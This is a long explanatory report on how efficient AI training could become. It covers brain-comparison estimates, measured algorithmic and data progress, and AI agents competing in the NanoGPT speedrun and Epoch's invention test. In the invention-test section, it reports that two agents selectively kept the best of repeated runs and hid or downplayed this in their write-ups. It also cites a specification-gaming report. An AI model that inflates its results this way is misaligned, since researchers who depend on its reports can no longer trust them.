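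They assume that training this AI takes 10^28 FLOP, and that each FLOP it uses when running is as useful as one in an expert's brain. Compared with 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient. They widen this to between two and six orders of magnitude, which Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute would also give.

They then list seven ways of improving on human learning and guess a range for each.

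| Source of improvement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 | 100,000 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 | 10 |
| Data of better quality | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| The best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 | 10 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290 | 9 × 10^13 |

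The reasons behind these ranges vary in strength. The relevance factor is partly arithmetic, because a person studies for at most eight hours a day and an AI could study for twenty-four. The quality factor is based on how much faster people learn from an outstanding teacher. The physical constraints are that signals cross the brain slowly, each synapse can adjust only to nearby activity, and the brain, unlike AI models, cannot use one set of connections in several places at once. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden roughly equate a doubling of computation with 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to a factor of ten. A better algorithm should exist because evolution searches blindly and the genome is short. Coordination could improve because AIs would not have to communicate with one another in words.

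The products are about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this total as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

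A companion note by Forethought, which also published the estimate, puts the figure at about 12. The note assumes 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 and uses Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning, so it is not an independent check.

### Weak points in the estimate

The largest factor, for more data, depends on a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learns from. DeepMind researchers fitted this one to language models in 2022, in what people call the Chinchilla paper:

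error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible error, which no predictor can remove because the earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. A model reaches a given error with the least compute when it is trained on around 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data, so the brain has only one piece of data for every 100,000 parameters.

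With those numbers, the size term of the formula is 0.007 and the data term is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little data. A much smaller model that saw more data could reach the same error with about 50,000 times less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch AI, calculated a similar figure of about 30,000 times (4.5 orders of magnitude) for Davidson and Houlden.

But the smaller model in this calculation would have about 250 million parameters, a sixth as many as GPT-2, and learn from 8 billion tokens. No model like that can do what an educated adult does, so the formula cannot describe brains correctly. Davidson and Houlden admit that brains may scale quite differently. They add that animals probably die too soon to make full use of their synapses. This is plausible, but without the formula there is no good way to quantify it.

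It is also odd that AI models already have some of the seven improvements. Language models are trained on plenty of data for each parameter, they use the same parameters in many places, and their training adjusts every parameter based on the final error. Yet they still need more computation than people do. These advantages would be further gains only for a learner that also had whatever makes brains efficient, and nobody knows whether the two can be combined.

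Multiplying the factors assumes that making one gain doesn't reduce the others. Suppose that only a third of a medical student's reading is relevant, and that a better textbook would let her learn three times as fast because it leaves out the irrelevant parts. Choosing relevant reading and using the better textbook would then let her learn three times as fast, not nine times. The factors for relevance and quality probably overlap in this way, as do those for human variation and a better algorithm. Coordination differs from the other factors because it raises what a team can achieve without necessarily helping any member learn.

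Multiplying all the low guesses together, and then all the high ones, also exaggerates the uncertainty. If each range is right and the seven errors are independent, the product will lie between about 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude nine times out of ten. If so, the cut from 14 to 10 is reasonable and the lower end of 4 is too cautious. But the ranges are guesses, and a mistake about how brains learn could shift several of them in the same direction.

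About half of the estimate comes from the three data factors, which have little to do with better-designed minds. They multiply to between 90 and 300,000,000, and the other four factors multiply to between 81 and 300,000. Preparing better lessons for an AI is a redesign of its training, but giving it more data of the same kind is not. Without the factor for more data, the remaining six come to about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude. The extra data would also have to be collected or generated. Under the 20-to-one rule, a learner with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be trained on 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, more than fifty times the number of tokens in Qwen3's training text.

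Davidson and Houlden say that their limits apply upwards, to how much more capable a system could become on a fixed amount of training. They agree that nobody could train an expert AI with 10^16 times less computation, which would leave 10^12 FLOP, or about a second of computation on a good phone. At the top of their range, 16 orders of magnitude, 10^28 FLOP would produce a mind as capable as present methods could make with 10^44. Nobody knows what such a mind could do, or whether present methods would keep improving up to 10^44 FLOP.

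Davidson and Houlden call the estimate guesswork and say it remains massively uncertain. They also note that gains this large would far exceed any in the historical record. The largest they found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level. The 2 to 6 orders of magnitude up to human learning are much better supported than the 4 to 10 beyond it, because the brain already learns at human efficiency and there is no example of anything that learns more efficiently.

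## The measured record of algorithmic progress

### Classical algorithms

Computer scientists have been improving algorithms for about eighty years, and a few have measured the results. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on satisfiability problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. Progress was fairly smooth and came mostly in small steps. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and faster computers seem to account for about half of that.

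Grace warned that people tend to write about the problems that have improved most. In satisfiability contests, solvers improved by only 5–15% a year, while surveys that chose their problems in hindsight reported considerably faster gains. The same caution applies to linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report that commercial linear programming software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, becoming nearly 700,000 times as fast. They knew of no related field that had improved as much over that period.

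*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduced this bias by taking 113 problems from 57 textbooks. It traced their histories through more than 1,100 papers. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if the number of steps it needed grew more slowly with the size of the problem, so the gains are larger for larger problems.

| Problem size | Problems that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
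|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

An average rate of improvement would describe very few of the problems. Algorithms for just under half of them hardly improved, while those for another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because the first known algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not.

The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 Jay Kadane had one that took about n. For a list of a million numbers, Kadane's method takes about a trillion times fewer steps. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Jayson Lynch compared this improvement with hardware, which became about 30,000 times faster in thirty years.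 Nobody can improve on the growth rate of Kadane's method, because any method has to read all n numbers.

Many other problems have reached the same point. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) looked for proofs of the least work that each of the 113 problems requires. The best known algorithm matched that limit for 64% of them and came close for another 15%. Researchers found better algorithms for about a third of the known problems in the 1970s but for only 7% in the 2010s, and Liu suggests the decline came because much of the work was already done.

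These proofs ignore constant factors, and some of them depend on conjectures. One such proof concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another (PREDICTION becomes PREDILECTION in two). The standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and in 2015 two teams showed that no method could be much faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The AI proofs of October 2026 refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the strong version implies, so the 2015 result no longer rules out a much faster method. There may still not be one, but Liu's 64% now looks too high.

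The limits also apply only to exact answers. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 problems to see how much computer scientists had gained by accepting a small error. Finding the exact shortest tour of 85,900 stops once took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But only about a fifth of the problems benefited from approximation. The room for improvement on well-defined problems has therefore ranged from nothing to a factor of a trillion or more, and it was rarely obvious beforehand which problems could be improved most.

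### Estimates from released models

Nobody has proved how much computation it takes to learn from text, so researchers estimate progress from the language models that companies have released. They collect each model's release date, training computation and a measure of its performance. Some then choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation, and draw a line through them to see how fast the required computation fell. Others fit a formula to all the models.

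The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a formula for this progress to data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell by a factor of about three each year, or by half about every eight months. Over a decade, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

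Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler formula. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and assumed that

score = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If a company trains several sizes of model in the same way, b is the same for all of them, so k can be estimated from their scores. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from computation alone would have taken e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. The k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, and the k from Llama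 3.1 alone gives about a twentyfold fall.

Falling prices are also evidence of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running models on science and mathematics tests between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that drop came from competition, so they separately examined open models, which sell for close to cost because any company can offer them. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. This estimate covers only running models, and the efficiency of training them may have improved at a different rate.

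*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the fastest rates. It fitted trend lines to the most efficient models of 2023–2025 at each level of capability. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. In early 2026 Anson Ho, who had led the 2024 work, reviewed all this evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess, which includes the training that follows initial training on text, was tenfold a year.

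| Source | What became cheaper | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a given accuracy in predicting text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given benchmark score | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given benchmark score | 3× | |
| MIRI | Training to a score that some model has already reached | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
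| Epoch AI | All training to a given capability | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges come from different methods, and those for MIRI and Epoch AI are partly judgement.

### Why the estimates differ

Matching an existing model's performance is easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Distillation can therefore make catch-up progress look very fast without helping anyone build the first model to reach a new level.

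The data are also sparse, because companies often keep their training computation secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. A trend fitted to a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that training efficiency improves fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold in a year.

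Fitting a formula avoids that mistake but requires other assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. But the companies with the most computation probably also have some of the best algorithms and data, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

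The rate of progress also varies with the level of performance, so there might be no single rate, even with perfect data. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

### Running the old algorithms again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) avoided many of these problems in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old designs themselves. They used ablation, which means undoing one change at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needs to reach the same error. On small models, they tested changes to how artificial neurons respond to their inputs, how the model keeps track of word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and how training adjusts the parameters. Most changes reduced the computation needed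 by less than a factor of two, and some barely reduced it.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern model needs 21.7 times less computation than the best design of the early 2010s, but in the experiments it needed only 7.9 times less. Davidson and Houlden multiplied seven guessed factors in the same way, so their product is probably too high.

That older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Google researchers introduced its replacement, the Transformer, in 2017. It can look back directly at every earlier word in its input. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. They also compared a modern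 Transformer with one built to an early recipe, and the modern one's advantage stayed about the same at every size.

Replacing the LSTM was thus a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithmic change whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Another was correcting how developers divided computation between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that developers should increase data just as fast as model size. The mistake hardly mattered for small models but became more serious as models grew.

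Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and rebalancing model size and training data reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, including an assumed factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the Transformer contributed about 8.5, the rebalancing 1.9 and everything else 1.4, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

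### A gain with no single size

An invented example shows why it matters whether a gain depends on scale. Suppose two training methods both reach an error of 8 with one unit of computation. The old method needs a hundredfold increase in computation each time it halves its error, while the new one needs only a tenfold increase.

| Error reached | Computation, old method | Computation, new method | Saving |
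|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 10× |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100× |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000× |

The size of the improvement depends on the scale of computation. A laboratory with one unit of computation would see no reason to switch to the new method. If a company adopts the new method and then increases its computation tenfold every year, comparing its models with the old method will show tenfold algorithmic progress a year. Comparing them with the new method will show none, because nobody has invented anything since the switch.

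The real gap between the LSTM and the Transformer widens much more slowly, but it has the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as computation grows, mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The smooth threefold rate in the 2024 estimate could therefore result mostly from one invention and steadily larger budgets.

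The 88% figure is less certain than it looks. It is a share of only the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a trend over about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may understate how well LSTMs could perform. Finally, the method counts only savings in computation, so it leaves out the benefit of a change that stops large training runs from failing, even if those runs would have been impossible without it.

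On the other hand, the experiments may understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with computation. Their estimates differ, at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold for only 10^20 in the other, but both are well above the assumed factor of two.

### The contribution of better data

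If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain such a gain, and suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

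Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this progress came from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do well. He also saw signs that changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to matter more again, such as a new optimiser called Muon and DeepSeek's more efficient method for using earlier words in a text.

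The best direct test so far is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to a huge set that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

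These savings also overlap. Multiplied together, they come to about 44-fold, but models with both the newest recipe and the newest data improved on those with the 2019 recipe and data by only about fifteenfold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is far below the threefold annual rate in the 2024 estimate. The experiment left out distillation, new sources of text and anything that helps only at larger scales.

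The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so useless pages take up space it needs, whereas a large one can learn from good and bad pages alike. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped when computation was scarce and did harm when there was enough of it. The measured advantage also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 web pages, but Patel and Han's test consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, which require little knowledge of such material.

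Gains from better data show that redesigning training works, but they are weaker evidence that much better ways of thinking exist.

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Steven Byrnes, who took part in the dispute over the brain's efficiency, divided algorithmic progress into five parts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026). His numbers are rough, and he says he has no experience training language models.

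Improvements to the core learning algorithm are the most relevant to the claim that intelligence can be substantially improved by redesign. Byrnes counts the Transformer as one of these and estimates that later ones probably gave less than a tenfold gain from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. A separate group of inventions let models handle much longer inputs. He considers these important but could not quantify their effect.

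Engineers also work hard to fit programs to particular chips. Early versions of a program may be twenty times slower than they need to be, but the possible gains are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips are busy 60% of the time. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and use falls to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company records a 1.5-fold gain from software and also counts all the new chips as extra computation, it has counted the same 1.5 twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put progress at about fourfold a year.

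Better data, including data from distillation, accounts for another part of the measured progress. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold annual fall in the cost of running a model, because small models improve whenever developers have better large ones for them to imitate.

The remaining changes gave models new abilities. They include training on human feedback, the use of tools, and reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Efficiency is a poor measure of such changes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training computation, but those models also used far more computation per answer.

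Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, fitting the program to the chips by 2.5, and better data by 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to match that total, so the check shows only that his account could be right.

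### How much room the record leaves

A past rate of improvement is weak evidence about how much improvement is left. In 1981, methods for the maximum subarray problem had been getting faster for four years, and one more step reached the limit. Linear-programming solvers kept doubling in speed for two decades. If present training methods are a thousand times less efficient than the best possible, progress at tenfold a year will reach the limit in three years. If they are a trillion times less efficient, it could continue for twelve. Unless progress slows well before the limit, the record up to now would look the same in both cases.

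A slowdown in progress would not by itself show that algorithms had reached their limits. When improvements to textbook algorithms became rarer after the 1970s, Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether researchers had reached the optimum, run out of easy ideas or moved on to other problems. Liu later showed that the algorithms for many of these problems had reached their limits, but could do so only because mathematicians had proved what the limits were. The estimates for language models also leave out how much research went into each gain.

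In Patel and Han's experiment, better recipes saved about 24% a year on fixed data, close to Byrnes's 30% for the core algorithm. Replacing the LSTM saved far more than all the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Byrnes concludes that developers quickly get close to the best that a given approach allows, a local optimum, and that large gains require a different approach. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the record for language models contains only one replacement as large as that of the LSTM, which is too few to estimate how often others will come or how large they will be.

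Efficiency gains that depended on growing computation may not continue without it. Forethought used an earlier version of the ablation study, which put the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold, or a doubling about every 7 months, with computation growing as it did. If computation had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or a doubling every 13 months, and almost all of it would have come from the switch to the Transformer. An AI improving its own training on a fixed number of chips would therefore probably progress more slowly than the headline rates suggest, unless it found another change as large as the Transformer.

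Forethought points out that if different algorithms become useful at different scales, those that help at 10^27 FLOP may be more numerous or more powerful than those that helped at 10^22, and researchers have had little time to look for them. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to progress at large scales, which could be faster or slower.

Data might also keep improving without much more computation. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements were the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked. But most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment came from the same public archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains.

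## Experiments in redesigning AI systems

In studies of released models, it is hard to separate the effects of better designs from those of larger budgets and better data. A contest can do this by requiring all entrants to use the same chips, train on the same text and reach the same error. Entrants can then finish sooner only by changing how the program learns or how well it uses the chips. Anyone with the same chips can also rerun the winning program to check the result.

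### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change the model's design, training method and code. Each run is timed until the model's error on unseen text falls to 3.28, meaning that it gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (e^−3.28, a geometric average).

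Training took about 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had counted 82 records. Together they cut the time to about 82 seconds, making training 33 times as fast. According to a post on Backlist (2026), the company Recursive used AI in June to cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, about a 35th of the original time.

Muon, a new optimiser, was the most original of the big improvements. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and Muon evens out each change so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest. It made training 21% faster, according to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, and developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Another entrant achieved a larger gain, 30%, with much less invention by switching to FlexAttention,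 a newly released tool for efficiently programming which earlier words a model uses. Most later gains were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ranks sixteen changes from 2025, and none saved more than about four seconds.

METR also sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from existing work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented another 1.6 times. Most of the speedup therefore came from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew.

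A contest on fixed chips also rewards engineering that makes the same calculations run faster. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model of GPT-2's level on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. The FLOP needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 25- to 40-fold over seven years. The rest of the speedup came from getting more FLOP per second out of the chips, for example by using less precise numbers.

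### Whether the gains are shrinking

The percentage gain per record shrank early on and then stopped shrinking. The first 18 records cut the time by an average of about 14% each. The next 64, from January 2025 to April 2026, cut it by 57% in total, or about 1.3% each, and none saved more than 8%. METR found no further decline within that period, and Recursive's record in June was a gain of 3%. The gains in seconds have become tiny, because a 1% gain saved 27 seconds in 2024 and saves less than one second now.

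The cost of each gain also rose once and then stayed level. METR estimates that a 1% improvement required about $200 of human work in the early months, when entrants were mostly copying known methods, and about $2,500 (16 hours) from 2025 on. Entrants spent roughly 1,650 hours on the whole contest.

These estimates are shaky. Two leading entrants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR also used a language model to estimate from the code how long each record took, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because they were too low for those six. For one record, the entrant remembered spending 40 hours, but the model's estimate was about seven. The totals also leave out most of the time people spent thinking and chatting about ideas, which one entrant put at about 500 hours over a year.

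METR was surprised that the cost had not risen, and doubts that it would stay level over a wider range. The cost was stable over only about a doubling of speed. This is some evidence that ideas do not always get rapidly harder to find, but a doubling is too small to show much about the millionfold gains that matter for an intelligence explosion.

### AI agents as entrants

By March 2026 the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Two of the other records were gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%, which are small compared with Muon's but about average for human records of the same period. Nobody outside the teams knows how much people guided these agents or how many attempts failed.

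METR therefore ran its own test, starting six models from a March 2026 record. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer said he would accept changes worth 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

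At METR's rate of $2,500 for a 1% gain, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because 70–90% of their spending went on computation, which METR left out of the human figure. The agents did better at low budgets. METR estimates that Opus 4.8 would achieve more than a person on any budget up to $3,300, and less on larger budgets. That limit would fall to $120 if the human cost of a 1% gain were $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it were $10,000.

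METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They quickly pick the apples there, and paying them to stay longer brings in few more. This would explain why a company cannot double its gain by running the same agent twice.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

Another track of the speedrun also fixes the data and architecture, and entrants compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps. They can change only the optimiser, the parameters' starting values, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A step may take any amount of time, so faster code doesn't help.

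Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry at the time. But the agents could read other entrants' proposals, and Opus's winning version relied heavily on methods that people had just published. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing. In the part of the experiment where the agents had to check every idea for novelty before testing it, neither improved on the baseline.

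In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the best human claim of 2,600. Most models had at least three runs, and Prime Intellect extended the most promising one after about a day.

| Model | Steps in best run | Share of human gap closed | Days |
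|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,110 | 26.1% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,120 | 24.6% | 1.9 |
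| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,220 | 10.1% | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3,230 | 8.7% | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day, or about 8% of the gap. Fable's lead is also partly due to its extra time. After 24 hours, it had closed 41% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 5.

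The models mostly found the same ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run or after their own code crashed, while stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable could no longer find any single change that helped, it made a modest escape from this local optimum by testing pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together.

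### Why the results disagree

Agents did much worse in *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology. Coding agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, without internet access, to repeat five months of human progress, and they recovered only 9.3% of it. They spent most of their computation adjusting settings, and even those that reasoned about new algorithms tended not to build them.

The 9.3% and 81.7% figures are shares of different things. The step-counting track lets entrants change only the optimiser and its settings, which suits agents that are good at tuning. Closing that track's entire gap would cut the number of steps by only 21%. Fable also had three times as long as the agents in Intology's test. METR's agents had a harder starting point than either group, because people and some earlier agents had already improved their starting program 77 times.

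Agents can also copy known improvements. METR discarded some early runs that started from a November 2024 record because the models seemed to have memorized later improvements. In one of these runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR found no sign that any model had learned of the records that followed its March 2026 starting point, so the gains of 1–1.5% are probably genuine discoveries. Prime Intellect cut off internet access in August, which prevents an agent from looking up an answer but not from using a paper in its training data. Fable's score may therefore be partly due to recall.

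Together, the tests suggest that the best agents can combine and tune known ideas about as well as strong human entrants, but rarely have new ones. This limits them less than one might expect, because people also got most of their 31-fold speedup from existing ideas. New ideas matter more for finding a design as different from current ones as the Transformer was from the LSTM.

A smaller contest had similar results. Entrants train an image classifier on one chip to recognise 94% of a standard set of small photographs as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the previous best time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes.

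### Epoch's invention test

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking two models to invent a technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

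On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training considerably slower, and the figure was only 15% when the two were compared after equal training time. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen (2026), which amounts to no improvement.

Fable and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept whichever happened to score best. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time they save.

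Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. These are early results about a single technique, and researchers usually publish the ideas that worked. An average human researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might well fail the test too.

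### Searching for algorithms with AlphaEvolve

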